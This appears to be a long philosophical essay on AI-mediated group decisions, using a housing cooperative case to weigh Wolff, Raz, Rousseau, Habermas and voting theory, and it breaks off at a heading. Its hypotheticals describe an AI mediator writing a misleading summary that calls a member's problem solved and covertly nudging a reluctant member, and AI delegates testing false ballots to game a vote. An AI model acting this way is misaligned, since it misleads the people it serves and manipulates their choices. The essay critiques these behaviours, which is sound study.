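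Even an accurate prediction of the night worker's vote is not consent, because people are bound only by what they have agreed to, and the worker has not agreed to a schedule. The prediction might still serve the worker better than their own vote, since a model that had read their considered opinion could rank the schedules more accurately than they could when tired and on a bus. That is a reason to let them vote after some sleep, and to show them the prediction and ask whether it is right.

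The argument has less force where predictions only help to find a proposal. Members who use the Habermas Machine still rank its drafts themselves, though they may have no good drafts to choose from. Wolff made a similar complaint about elections. With three possible positions on farming, four on medical care, two on the draft and three on civil rights, there are 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible platforms, but voters choose from a handful of candidates, so most have already compromised before they vote. A group of five can easily fix this, since a member who dislikes every draft can add another.

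### Signing words that someone else wrote

People often commit themselves in words they did not write. Lawyers draft their contracts, campaigners draft their petitions, and couples say vows that are centuries old. If autonomy required original wording, hardly anyone would have made an autonomous commitment, so the objection to machine-written positions has to be about something other than who wrote the words.

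Wolff distinguishes two ways of learning from others. Mathematicians learn from other mathematicians by following a proof and seeing that it is valid, even if they would never have thought of it. People learn from an explorer by believing reports about places they can't see. Wolff allows autonomous people to learn about their moral obligations only in the mathematician's way. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* describes a similar criticism of moral testimony, which holds that nobody can have a right to be believed about moral matters, because people who simply took another's word would fail in their duty to form their own moral beliefs.

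Suppose the AI had written in its draft, "It is fair to finish quickly, because the pipes will not last the winter and one member's lost sleep is a smaller harm than five flooded homes." The night worker could have examined that argument and adopted or rejected it. The page they read on the bus described broad support and a solved problem but contained no argument to examine. A fair test of whether a signed position belongs to the signer would be whether they could give its reasons in their own words and would have noticed if the text's content had been different.

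The test is harder to apply to the facts in a summary. The other four read that the member with the concern had found a solution. They took this on trust, as people take an explorer's report, but it was misleading, because a sofa that might work some of the time is not a solution. They could have checked by asking their housemate, but in a consultation of ten thousand, most members will have to trust the mediator's account. This view is demanding. Wolff thought that American citizens had a duty to learn enough science to follow debates on nuclear policy. Most people will not do that, but a mediator can at least link each claim in its summary to the words it is based on, so that those who want to check it can.

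### What counts as manipulation

A mediator that communicates privately with each member can also steer them without their noticing. Judging when this is wrong requires a definition of manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) provides the one most used in debates about technology, "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making".

They distinguish two ways of influencing a choice: changing the options and changing how the person understands them. Persuasion can do either, so long as it is open and leaves the choice with the person. A neighbour could persuade the night worker by arguing that the pipes will burst or by offering to pay for a quiet room. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. If the four threatened to evict the night worker, the worker would know what was happening and could later explain that they'd had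 no choice. A manipulated person doesn't know what is happening. Suppose the AI has gathered from earlier chats that the night worker dreads being the awkward neighbour, so it mentions, as if in passing, that the others are all waiting. The remark is true, so there is no deception, but it works because the night worker doesn't know why the AI made it.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of the setting that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or much altering their economic incentives, such as a cafeteria's placing fruit at eye level. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. Nutrition labels are not manipulative by this definition, because shoppers know why they are there and the labels help them think. A Minnesota campaign that told residents that 90 per cent of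 them paid their taxes is more doubtful, since its purpose may not have been apparent. The four signatures on the cooperative's page are the same type of nudge. They are information if the AI showed them because members are entitled to know who has signed, but closer to manipulation if it waited for four signatures before writing to the member most likely to object.

This definition strictly requires only that manipulation be hidden. Manipulators usually succeed by exploiting a weakness and targeting a particular person, and targeting makes the practice more worrying. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by the same three philosophers, includes both elements in its definition of online manipulation. A private chat suits such targeting very well because it reveals one member's weak points and no other member is there to object.

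Critics have raised several objections to the definition. The philosopher Robert Noggle holds that manipulators push people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what these ideally should be. Susser and colleagues reply with an example in which friends know you want to drink less and secretly arrange for you to see articles on the calories in alcohol. You make a better decision by your own standards, but still feel manipulated when you find out. The example seems right, and it means a mediator can't defend hidden influence by showing that the plan was good for the person.

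Anne Barnhill objects that manipulation can be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues answer that people who can't resist an open guilt trip have been coerced, while those who could have resisted were merely moved by a bad reason. This answer is too simple, because guilt can wear people down without removing their options, and most people would call a relative who relied on it manipulative. Whether or not this counts as manipulation, an AI would be treating the night worker badly if it openly and repeatedly told them how disappointed everyone would be.

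Sunstein objects that nobody can say how much has to be disclosed before an influence stops being hidden. Susser and colleagues say that a cigarette packet need not explain the psychology of its warning picture, because people correctly assume that health officials are trying to frighten them into quitting. The same picture would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to drive smokers towards drink. This gives a usable standard for mediators, which is that an influence is hidden when people's ordinary assumptions about it are false. Members will assume that a mediator is neutral between the plans. If its developer has tuned it to get signatures as fast as possible, that assumption is false and, even if the chat is friendly, the influence is hidden.

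The definition fits AI least well where Susser and colleagues require that someone intend the influence to be hidden. A model trained to secure agreement might learn to mention waiting neighbours because the remark had worked before, without anyone having planned it. Some critics would instead define manipulation as careless influence, which would cover this case. Susser and colleagues' account can also cover much of it, because it includes manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A developer who sees the pattern in the transcripts and does nothing about it is engaged in such a practice.

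### Raz's defence of following an authority

The best-known reply to Wolff comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". Raz thought this could help the person who gives up the decision.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the two conditions an authority has to meet. Under the *normal justification thesis*, people must do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the *independence condition*, acting on the right reasons in the matter at hand must be more important than deciding for oneself. When both conditions hold, members don't weigh the authority's directive alongside the reasons it was based on, because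 the directive replaces those reasons, much as a judge's verdict replaces the arguments of the two sides.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys but wants the club to run well should follow the rule. If the decision were an important exercise of the member's autonomy, the independence condition might fail. In the cooperative, an AI could well have this kind of authority over the order in which the plumbers visit the five bathrooms, because it has everyone's calendar, any sensible order will do, and no one's self-government depends on their place in the order. The same reasoning doesn't extend to deciding whether one member goes without sleep for six weeks.

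Raz's account therefore refutes the claim that authority and autonomy must always conflict, and it explains why Wolff's patient is right to follow the doctor. But some tension remains. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if the account succeeds, people give up one aspect of their autonomy for another, because they act more successfully on their own reasons but do less of the judging themselves. This fairly describes the trade-off in using an AI mediator, which members can reasonably accept for plumbers' visits and refuse for sleep.

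They may also find it hard to tell whether the conditions hold. Placani points out that people may have no way to compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it themselves, and may not be able to know whether the authority has improved their decisions at all. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, makes the deeper objection that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. If one of the five were a plumber, the others would be foolish to ignore the plumber's advice, but that would not give the plumber a right to give them orders. Similarly, an AI's excellent record is a reason to listen to it, but its right to decide would have to come from something more, such as the members' agreement.

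### Wollheim's voting machine

Even if the members agree on a procedure, one of them may lose. In 1962 the philosopher Richard Wollheim imagined a machine that takes in citizens' choices and produces the democratic result. The night worker believes that the house ought to choose the slow schedule but, as a democrat, also believes that it ought to do what the machine selects. If the machine selects the fast schedule, the night worker seems to believe both that the house ought to choose the slow schedule and that it ought to choose the fast one.

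González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, considers two solutions to the paradox and rejects both. One is that the night worker may have wanted the slow schedule only if most of the others did too. Some people do choose this way. González-Ricoy imagines Mary, who doesn't trust her own taste in restaurants and votes for whatever she expects her friends to order. That works while her friends have tastes of their own, but if they were all like Mary, there would be no independent preferences to count. A mediator that tells members how much support a draft is likely to get before asking their opinion encourages all of them to behave like Mary.

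Or perhaps the night worker accepts the result only out of prudence, and would impose the slow schedule if they could. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that holding a principle regardless of other people's opinions means "in effect setting yourself up as a dictator". González-Ricoy answers that people who have the power to get their way can still believe they should use it only by democratic means. Research in social psychology supports this, since people decide how far to defer to an authority mainly by whether its procedures are fair.

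Rousseau's bolder solution was to claim that being outvoted shows dissenters were mistaken about what they really wanted. Wolff explains the idea with a traveller who wants to go to Boston but runs for the Philadelphia train. A conductor who pushes the traveller onto the right train makes them do what they want. The comparison holds only if everyone shares the same goal and the majority knows how to reach it, and Wolff finds no reason to assume that majorities are always right. The members of the cooperative don't share a goal, so it would make no sense for an AI to tell the night worker that the vote had revealed their true preference.

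González-Ricoy's own solution is that the two beliefs answer to different principles. A person can consistently believe that the slow schedule is better, which is a judgement about substance, and that the house should now carry out the fast one, which is a judgement about procedure. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* reaches a similar result by arguing that the voter is answering two different questions. González-Ricoy gives three reasons to respect a fair procedure even when it produces the wrong decision: people reasonably disagree about what is just, overriding them for their own good would be paternalistic, and citizens have a right to make their own mistakes together.

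Wolff would say that the procedural belief surrenders autonomy. That seems too harsh on someone who keeps and states their opinion and has reasons for accepting the result. But González-Ricoy assumes that the procedure treats each person's contribution equally, has proper channels for dissent, and affects only the group's members. Five private chats and a one-page summary don't obviously meet the first two conditions.

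The solution also shows that a single signature can't distinguish accepting a decision from agreeing with it. The night worker could have honestly said "I will go along with the fast schedule" while denying that the fast schedule was right. Mediators that draft a shared position and invite everyone to endorse it tend to merge the two, so a dissenter must either withhold cooperation or appear to have changed their mind.

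### From a right to refuse to a veto

The strongest protection would be a veto, which lets a member block an outcome, either on any matter or on a defined set of matters. Wolff's ideal gives everyone a veto on everything, and he admits that a single negative vote would then defeat any motion. Such groups can last if an all-absorbing ideal unites them, as in some kibbutzim, or if every member gains more by compromising than by leaving, but most groups don't meet either condition for long.

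A veto is also power over other people. When one member blocks the motion, the other four have to live with the old pipes, even though Wolff could reply that a blocked motion commands nobody to do anything. A universal veto protects each member from the majority, but it also lets whoever is most willing to wait demand payment from the others. The four gain £2,400 between them from the fast schedule, so a night worker who loses £1,500 could hold out for nearly £2,400.

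Unanimity makes more sense as a requirement on the procedure. Wolff describes a community that agrees unanimously on principles for arbitrating its disputes. On his account, a member who later loses must obey the arbitration board "whatever it decides", but keeps their autonomy because the principles came from their own will. It is hard to see why a unanimous promise to accept arbitration preserves autonomy if a unanimous promise to accept majority rule is slavery. The best answer is that members can judge in advance whether principles of arbitration are fair, whereas a bare majority may decide anything. If that is right, five people could bind themselves to an AI mediator without losing autonomy, provided that they had all approved the principles it works by and could tell whether it kept to them. Agreeing only to accept whichever statement wins would not be enough.

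One option between a general veto and no veto is to give each member a protected private sphere, a set of matters they decide alone. Rawls and Nozick give good reasons to do so. No gain to the others entitles the household to decide what medicine the night worker takes or who may sleep in their bed. The boundary is hard to draw because noise goes through walls, and someone has to decide whether it counts as a private matter. The economist Amartya Sen proved that even very small spheres can conflict with preferences that all the members share.

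The arguments about votes, wording and manipulation firmly support only a right to refuse. No one may count a prediction as a member's vote, put the member's name to a position they have not accepted, or obtain their acceptance by hidden means. This right restricts the group very little. The four could still have adopted the fast schedule under a majority rule in the house's constitution, and the record would have shown four in favour, one against, and the problem of sleep unsolved. But the night worker would still have been awake at nine in the morning. To protect their sleep, all five members would have had to accept a rule, before anyone knew who would be working nights, that no repair may deprive a member of six weeks' sleep unless the others find them somewhere else to sleep.

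## The case that people govern themselves together

A house rule that protects everyone's sleep limits what the group may do, but only the group can make it. The night worker couldn't have created it alone, because it would protect nobody unless the other four agreed to be bound by it. Some philosophers think all self-government is like this. They argue that people control their own lives only if they share in making the rules they live under, and that a group has a common good only if its members are self-governing. When autonomy and the collective interest seem to conflict, these philosophers first ask whether the members really made the decision together.

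### Rousseau's general will

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau sought a form of association that protects each member with the strength of all, yet leaves each member obeying only themselves. He argued that people stay free under laws they make together. He called the group's will the *general will* when it aims at the good of all its members, and distinguished it from the "will of all", the sum of what each member wants for themselves.

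Four members of the cooperative asked which schedule would suit them, and the sum of such answers is what Rousseau called the will of all. To find the general will, each member would have to ask which rule about repairs all five should live under. Rousseau required that a law come from everyone and apply to everyone. "The house finds a quiet room for anyone who sleeps by day" applies to everyone because any member might switch to night work. But a rule with general wording can still burden only one person. "Drilling starts at seven" also covers all five flats, but only one member loses sleep over it.

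Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that Rousseau used "the general will" to mean both the result of a majority vote under certain conditions and the decision each person would reach after due reflection. These can differ, which is why Rousseau had to claim that outvoted citizens were mistaken about what they wanted.

Rousseau thought that well-informed citizens would do best if they did not communicate before voting, because discussion creates factions. If each stated only their own opinion, the many small differences would cancel out. An AI that collects five private opinions comes close to this process, so anyone who objects that the members never meet can't appeal to Rousseau. But he would have rejected AI delegates, because he believed that nobody can will on another's behalf, and that the English, who elected a parliament to make their laws,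 were free only on election days.

### Forced to be free

Rousseau also wrote that the whole body of citizens must compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, which means that the person will be "forced to be free". Berlin thought such phrases showed the danger of positive liberty. A theory first divides a person into a higher self that reasons and a lower self that merely wants things, then identifies the higher self with something larger, such as a church or a state. Anyone who claims to know what the larger whole requires can then coerce people and tell them that this is what they really want.

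A preference predictor could put numbers on such claims, for example a 90 per cent probability that the night worker would favour the fast schedule after reflecting for a month. Even if the estimate were sound, the four would be using it against someone who has not done that reflecting.

Rousseau's defenders reply that he meant a narrower case. Suppose a neighbour votes to share the cost of the pipes and then refuses to pay. The others' plans now depend on that neighbour's goodwill, and Rousseau thought being free meant above all not depending on another person's will. Making the neighbour pay frees the other four from this dependence, but it is harder to see how it frees the neighbour. Berlin insisted that liberty lost for the sake of justice is still lost, and it seems more honest to tell the neighbour to pay because that is fair than because it makes them free.

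Habermas developed a better reply, in which he rejects the idea that anyone can know a group's will apart from the process by which its members form it.

### Habermas on private and public autonomy

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas argued that philosophers had wrongly treated individual rights and popular sovereignty as rivals. Liberals put rights first, and so limited the people in ways they had not chosen. Rousseau's followers put the people's will first, which allowed that will to override rights. Habermas used "private autonomy" for people's freedom to live their own lives under the law and "public autonomy" for their share in making that law, and he claimed that each presupposes the other.

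Habermas started from the principle that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. People who want to govern their common life by law on this principle have to grant one another rights, including equal liberties, membership, access to the courts, an equal chance to take part in making law, and the living conditions needed to use the other rights.

Public autonomy depends on private autonomy because people who could lose their home for speaking up can't take part freely. The reverse is also true, because someone has to decide what equal rights mean in practice. Habermas used the example of equality between the sexes, where laws that gave women special protection at work sometimes made employers more willing to dismiss them. He concluded that lawmakers could not determine in advance which differences should count, and that women had to debate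 the matter in public themselves.

The night worker needs public autonomy for the same reason. All five accept that they have an equal right to use their homes. But four people who sleep at night will probably assume that quiet hours run from eleven to seven, until someone who sleeps by day tells them otherwise.

Habermas also left people free to stay out of the discussion. In his view, private autonomy includes not having to give others reasons for what one does within one's rights. The night worker doesn't have to justify working nights to the rest of the house. Citizens may obey a law for any reason they like, so nobody can demand that they also want it. This answers much of Berlin's worry, although a member who loses a vote still has to put up with the drill.

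Habermas explained why a group needs both private and public autonomy, but that does not mean the two never conflict. He did not show how to settle such a conflict, for example how much sleep one person should give up when the discussion is over and the pipes are about to burst.

### Relational autonomy

Another argument for interdependence concerns people's ability to make up their own minds. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) features feminist philosophers who rejected the picture of the autonomous person as self-sufficient. The editors use "relational autonomy" as an umbrella term for accounts that start from the fact that people's identities form within social relationships. *AI enters public discourse* describes a related argument by Habermas that persons are formed socially, through exchanging reasons with their peers.

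Some of these accounts are causal, holding that relationships build or damage the abilities autonomy requires, such as imagining alternatives and trusting one's own judgement. The philosopher Paul Benson discussed a woman whose husband convinces her that she is losing her mind. She still has desires and can reflect on them, but she no longer sees herself as someone fit to answer for what she does. Frankfurt's test checks how a person's desires fit together, so it could miss this problem.

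Other accounts are constitutive. They hold that autonomy partly consists in having the right relations with others. For Marina Oshana, contented slaves are not autonomous, however well their lives match their desires, because someone else has authority over them. This version runs into Berlin's danger, because if deferential people don't count as autonomous, others may feel entitled to discount what they say they want. John Christman has criticised constitutive accounts on similar grounds. The causal version is safer because it gives a group a reason to improve the conditions in which members form their judgements, without setting aside the judgements they have now.

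On the causal view, it matters who answers an objection. If the night worker raises the problem of sleep and a neighbour replies, the night worker learns that the neighbours have to deal with such problems. If the night worker tells an AI instead and then reads that "the member has found a solution", they may learn that there is little point in raising the next problem. The Habermas Machine experiments could not have tested this prediction, because they lasted three weeks at most and mainly measured what people thought of the statements and the issues.

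### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

People who think of self-government as a joint activity care about how a group reaches agreement, so they have been among the sharpest critics of the Habermas Machine, as was Habermas himself. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) relays a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report in which he complained that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion.

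Palomo Hernández says the misunderstanding comes from the role of agreement in the theory. In his late work Habermas called consensus "unattainable". People who argue in good faith are *oriented* towards agreement, in that they hope to convince others and are open to being convinced, but the discussion doesn't fail if they end up disagreeing. The five neighbours could argue about pipes all evening without changing anyone's mind, then take a vote, and they would still have deliberated well.

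In the *Science* experiments, by contrast, members only wrote and ranked texts in private, so Palomo Hernández concludes that an exchange of arguments between peers can't explain why anyone changed their mind. That goes slightly too far, because a group statement can carry one member's argument to another, although the member who reads it can't question the person who made it. The four neighbours, for example, couldn't ask how many days a week the friend's sofa was free. Reber, in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, says such tools resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation.

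Palomo Hernández also objects to the way the researchers set the agenda. They had a language model generate questions from examples they had written, which ranged from corporate taxes to whether reading horoscopes is good for people, and then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Habermas holds that people should be free to challenge any topic and the procedure itself. Palomo Hernández accepts that this objection applies more to the experiments than to the tool, because a group could bring its own question. The charge that the machine's standard of fairness is utilitarian is only partly right. It fits the later system, which counts rankings, less well than a 2022 forerunner, which picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement.

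Another complaint is that the process treats people only as individuals. Palomo Hernández argues that parties, associations and other collective bodies have to connect a small group's discussion with the wider public, but they have no role in the machine's process. A tenants' union, for example, might have told the night worker how other buildings handle daytime drilling, information that software consulting ten thousand people one at a time would not provide.

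In *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine citizens in separate pods, each dealing only with the machine. Sætra argues that people come to understand what others value through the friction this arrangement avoids. Sætra also criticises the researchers for not measuring whether participants came to respect, trust or feel for one another. The researchers could have asked members about each other before and after. Without such figures, nobody knows whether a group that endorses a statement has become any better at living together.

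Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks that an artificial generator of consensus raises problems about moral inclusivity, practical autonomy and the nature of the agreement itself. One reading of the last problem is that five people may accept the same text for different reasons, without having offered one another any reasons, and so have no shared justification for it.

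Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, accept that members who never meet build little trust or empathy. But they point out that groups deliberate for different purposes. Former enemies may need to build trust, while a committee may only need to settle the wording of a document, and whether contact leads to better proposals is an open empirical question. They add that a decision may affect millions of people, and if meeting in person limits the process to a few hundred of them, the rest are left out.

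Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, which partly answers Sætra, although people can learn what their neighbours think without liking them any more. Groups can also use AI without isolating their members. At the talk The GovLab described, Tessler favoured hybrids that keep parts of ordinary discussion. Tessler and colleagues cite a study of Stanford University's online platform, where an automated moderator runs video discussions between people. Participants rated these discussions as highly as ones moderated by humans. The complaint about isolation therefore applies much less to AI mediators that help members talk to each other than to those that keep them apart.

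Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement could take the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y" and so provide an agenda for the next discussion. That would answer Palomo Hernández in principle, and it would partly answer Volpe, since members would be accepting a shared description of their positions rather than a conclusion. But a statement that describes a disagreement honestly would have to beat one that plays it down in the machine's simulated election, and members may well prefer the latter. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that the public could use such tools to choose the questions for a citizens' assembly, which is a better arrangement than the one in their experiments.

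### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

Habermas described democratic politics as having two tracks. On the informal track, people in cafés, associations and online forums discover problems and try out arguments without having to decide anything. On the formal track, parliaments, courts and agencies make binding decisions and justify them to the public. Lazar and Manuali would limit language models to the informal track.

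They derive this from six values that democracy serves, three of which matter in themselves. *Equality* means that all citizens share equally in controlling political power, even though only some hold office. *Authorisation* means that those who govern have the public's permission and must answer to the public. *Participation* matters because taking part in politics can itself be part of a good life.

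The other three values come from what democracy achieves. It brings *conciliation* between people with opposed interests, partly because a fair and visible procedure gives the losers a reason to accept the result. It allows *transformation*, in which people change their preferences by dealing with one another. And it draws on *collective intelligence*, the knowledge scattered among many people.

Accurate summaries serve these values well because they make it easier for a government to hear from many people and for citizens to see the reasons on the other side. But a summary that leaves out the few people whom a policy would seriously harm damages both equality and conciliation. AI delegates serve these values less well, because citizens don't become better at politics by having software do it for them. Lazar and Manuali grant that a good delegate might represent a citizen more faithfully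 than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running.

They see little need for AI-written compromises, because in open political debate someone has usually proposed the compromise already, and the parties lack the will to accept it. That is plausible for a parliament, but less so for the five tired people, because none of them had thought of paying for a room.

Their main argument is that a procedure for settling clashes of interest has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote with constitutional protection for basic rights and persistent minorities meets this standard, but a language model doesn't, and people will try to steer it with carefully written inputs when much is at stake. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that we can learn much about real politics from the experiments. Unlike the night worker, the participants were like jurors,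 calmly discussing matters that mostly did not concern them, and almost any method would look good under such conditions.

On the informal track, they would have language models translate and simplify official information, help people search for it, moderate online discussions and reorder social media feeds to polarise people less. Citizens could also explore one another's views in AI-supported forums, as long as the forums aren't presented as settling anything. They admit that there is no sharp boundary between formal and informal politics, and advise developers to prefer projects nearer the informal end.

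### A guide that never binds

Revel and Pénigaud reach a similar limit by asking why a sufficiently good AI should not replace voting. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country. They object that the people have no definite will for Multivac to identify, however good it is.

One of their reasons is that reasonable ways of counting the same opinions can produce different winners. Suppose one neighbour takes the night worker's side, so that three members rank the plans Fast, Room, Slow and two rank them Room, Slow, Fast. Fast wins three to two if only first choices count. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, Room wins seven to six. Another reason is that the result can depend on how the group collects opinions. A secret ballot shields people from pressure, while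 an open one makes them answer for their votes, and neither has a better claim to reveal what people really want. A third reason is that people don't agree on what the general will consists of.

Revel and Pénigaud call a good summary of a group's views a "reasonable representation". It responds to real changes in opinion, but it is still an interpretation and may be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which helps travellers find their way without prescribing a route. They propose tools called AI Reflectors, which would question people privately, offer facts and opposing arguments, and then summarise where the group agrees and where it cannot.

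This adds to the reply to Berlin. If a representation could embody the people's will perfectly, those in power could silence opponents in the name of a will the opponents supposedly share. As long as everyone knows that each summary is incomplete, dissenters can say it has left them out.

Indeterminacy alone doesn't show that AI summaries must never be binding, because a majority vote is also just one way of counting, and it binds people every day. Revel and Pénigaud anticipate this objection, and their case depends mostly on other reasons. Everyone can see how a vote works and knows that everyone else can too. Citizens can hold officials responsible and know roughly what they stand for, whereas a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. And people who defer to an AI because it is supposed to know best no longer authorise it as equals who might change their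 minds. Better engineering might weaken the worry about transparency, since a group can already inspect the Habermas Machine's counting rule, but the worry about deference grows as the AI improves.

They acknowledge a drawback of their own proposal. A citizens' assembly can meet for up to nine months, and its members come to see themselves as a body responsible for its proposals. People whose opinions a model has merged never become a group in this sense, so no collective agent makes their collective judgement. That is a serious loss for anyone who thinks of self-government as something people do together. But assemblies have weaknesses too. Typically only 8 to 13 per cent of those invited agree to take part, and close bonds can make members conform.

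Revel and Pénigaud also suggest that Reflectors would avoid the influence of the organisers who frame an assembly's questions and choose its experts. This seems too hopeful, because someone still has to choose the model and write its instructions.

### When advice amounts to a decision

Both proposals let AI advise and leave the decision to people. Formally, people keep the decision as long as they can reject the advice. But suppose a town council receives an AI summary of ten thousand comments every month and always adopts the summary's main recommendation. The council still holds the legal power, yet a different recommendation would have led to a different policy.

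Sætra worries about this because participants in the *Science* experiments saw the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. People who believe a text is neutral may examine it less closely. Tessler and colleagues are more concerned about the opposite problem, "algorithmic aversion", in which people distrust an algorithm even when it does better than humans. They recommend explaining how the system works, publishing its test results and letting members see and correct its predictions of their views. Corrections would help with both problems. Explanations and good test results would mainly increase trust, and people can trust even a good system too much.

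Revel and Pénigaud see overreliance as the central danger, because people may come to treat a summary as the group's actual judgement. They ask who would be qualified to resist an adviser that everyone believed to be superintelligent. If nobody would be, the right to reject its advice would offer very little protection.

How often a group accepts advice doesn't show whether it has handed over the decision, since a house that adopts 98 of 100 drafts may simply have a good drafter. To find out, researchers could take many groups with similar views and give a draft for the fast schedule to half of them and a draft for the slow one to the rest. If nearly every group adopted whichever draft it received, the drafts would be determining the outcome. If groups usually rejected drafts that fitted their views badly, they would still be deciding for themselves, even if they accepted most drafts in ordinary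 use. The charity experiment described earlier hints at an effect between these extremes, since its AI facilitators had no vote but still seem to have shifted some of the money.

The rule that AI may advise but not decide therefore settles who is responsible for a decision and who can reverse it, but it doesn't limit how much the advice influences the result. Before a national vote, people may have newspapers, opposition parties and months of argument to help them find out what a summary left out. In the cooperative, four members signed within an hour of receiving a page that was their only account of the night worker's problem. If the page had said that one member would lose six weeks' sleep and had found no reliable way to avoid it, some of the four might have waited, even if what they wanted for themselves hadn't changed.

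## Whether any decision rule can protect both

The four members would have learned from an honest summary how the fast schedule burdens the night worker, but not how heavily to weigh that burden against their own convenience. A group needs an aggregation rule to set that weight, and rules differ greatly in how much they give the burden.

Suppose the five agree to rate three plans from 1 to 10. Plan A is the fast schedule and plan B is the slow one. Under plan C, a compromise from the AI, the crew drills from noon for nine weeks, so the night worker (member 5) gets about four hours' sleep. For now, everyone rates honestly.

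| Plan | Ratings of members 1 to 5 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 37 | 1 | 6,561 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 6 | 7,776 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 7, 4 | 35 | 4 | 14,336 |

Plan A has the highest sum of ratings. Plan B wins under maximin, which picks the plan whose lowest rating is highest. Plan C has the highest product of ratings, a measure that heavily penalises a plan for one very low score. If any member may veto a plan they rate below 5, the night worker can veto A and C, which leaves B.

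The members could also vote on the plans two at a time. A beats B by four votes to one and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, gives the same result.

The Schulze method differs from simple voting on pairs only when the majorities form a circle. Suppose four members of a nine-person house rank the plans A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by six votes to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. The method treats each victory as a link whose strength is the winner's number of votes, and a chain of victories is as strong as its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of six, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of five. A's direct victory over B also has a strength of six, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of five, so A wins.

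In the five-member house, whoever chooses the decision rule therefore settles the dispute. When an AI mediates, that person may be a developer who doesn't know the house exists.

### What the rules assume about comparing people

Adding up ratings makes sense only if a point is worth the same for everybody. Suppose the night worker rates sparingly, so that one of their points is worth two of a neighbour's. On the neighbours' scale, the night worker's ratings would be 2, 12 and 8 instead of 1, 6 and 4. The sums would then be 38 for A, 36 for B and 39 for C, so C would win instead of A.

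Now suppose the points are the same size, but the night worker is gloomy and marks everything three points lower than a neighbour would. The night worker's corrected ratings are 4 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C. A still has the highest sum, since every total has risen by three. But the lowest ratings are now 4 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so the maximin choice changes from B to C. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the sum requires comparable *units* of welfare, so that one person's gain can be set against another's loss, while maximin requires comparable *levels*, so that we can say who is worst off.

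The size of a point on one member's scale doesn't affect which option has the highest product. Doubling all the night worker's ratings, for example, doubles every product and leaves C on top. But the winner can depend on where the scale starts. With the correction for gloominess, the products are 26,244 for A, 11,664 for B and 25,088 for C, so A wins. A veto on ratings below 5 works only if a 5 marks the limit of what is bearable for every member.

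The great attraction of votes on pairs and the Schulze method is that they don't require comparing one person's welfare with another's. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no rule based on rankings alone can meet five conditions that all seem modest. The rule must accept any set of rankings, produce a consistent order, follow a unanimous preference, rank any two options only by how members rank those two, and have no dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some rules can meet all five if they use comparisons of people's levels or units of welfare.

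The Schulze method breaks the condition that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how members rank those two. A wins in the nine-member house, but if the AI had never drafted B, C would have beaten A by five votes to four. A mediator that decides which losing drafts reach the ballot can therefore affect which draft wins.

Comparing people's hardships is also more feasible than it sounds. Nobody can directly measure whose misery is greater, but the house can count hours of sleep and weeks without a bathroom. The scale needs some care, though, because its lower limit can change which plan wins. On a scale from 1 to 10, the night worker can't rate plan A below 1, however bad the drilling would be. If the scale had let them give it −2, A's sum would have been 34 and C would have won.

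### Reporting a 1 instead of a 4

Someone who is about to lose six weeks' sleep may not rate the options honestly. Under the product rule, C wins if the night worker gives it their honest rating of 4. If they report 1 instead, C's product falls from 14,336 to 3,584, and B, which they prefer, wins with 7,776.

The neighbours can exaggerate too. If member 1 expects this and marks B as a 5 instead of a 6, B's product falls to 6,480. A then wins with 6,561, and the night worker ends up with their worst plan because they exaggerated how bad the compromise was.

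When members submit rankings, they can't exaggerate how strongly they feel, but they can still misreport the order. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule accepts any rankings, always picks one winner and could pick at least three different ones, it either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a member for misreporting. A common reply is that people seldom know enough about one another's preferences to work out a profitable lie, and that for some rules the calculation is very hard. This is more reassuring for five tired neighbours than for AI delegates, which could use a preference predictor to estimate everyone else's ballot and then test thousands of false ballots of their own.

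### Welfare functions in a language model

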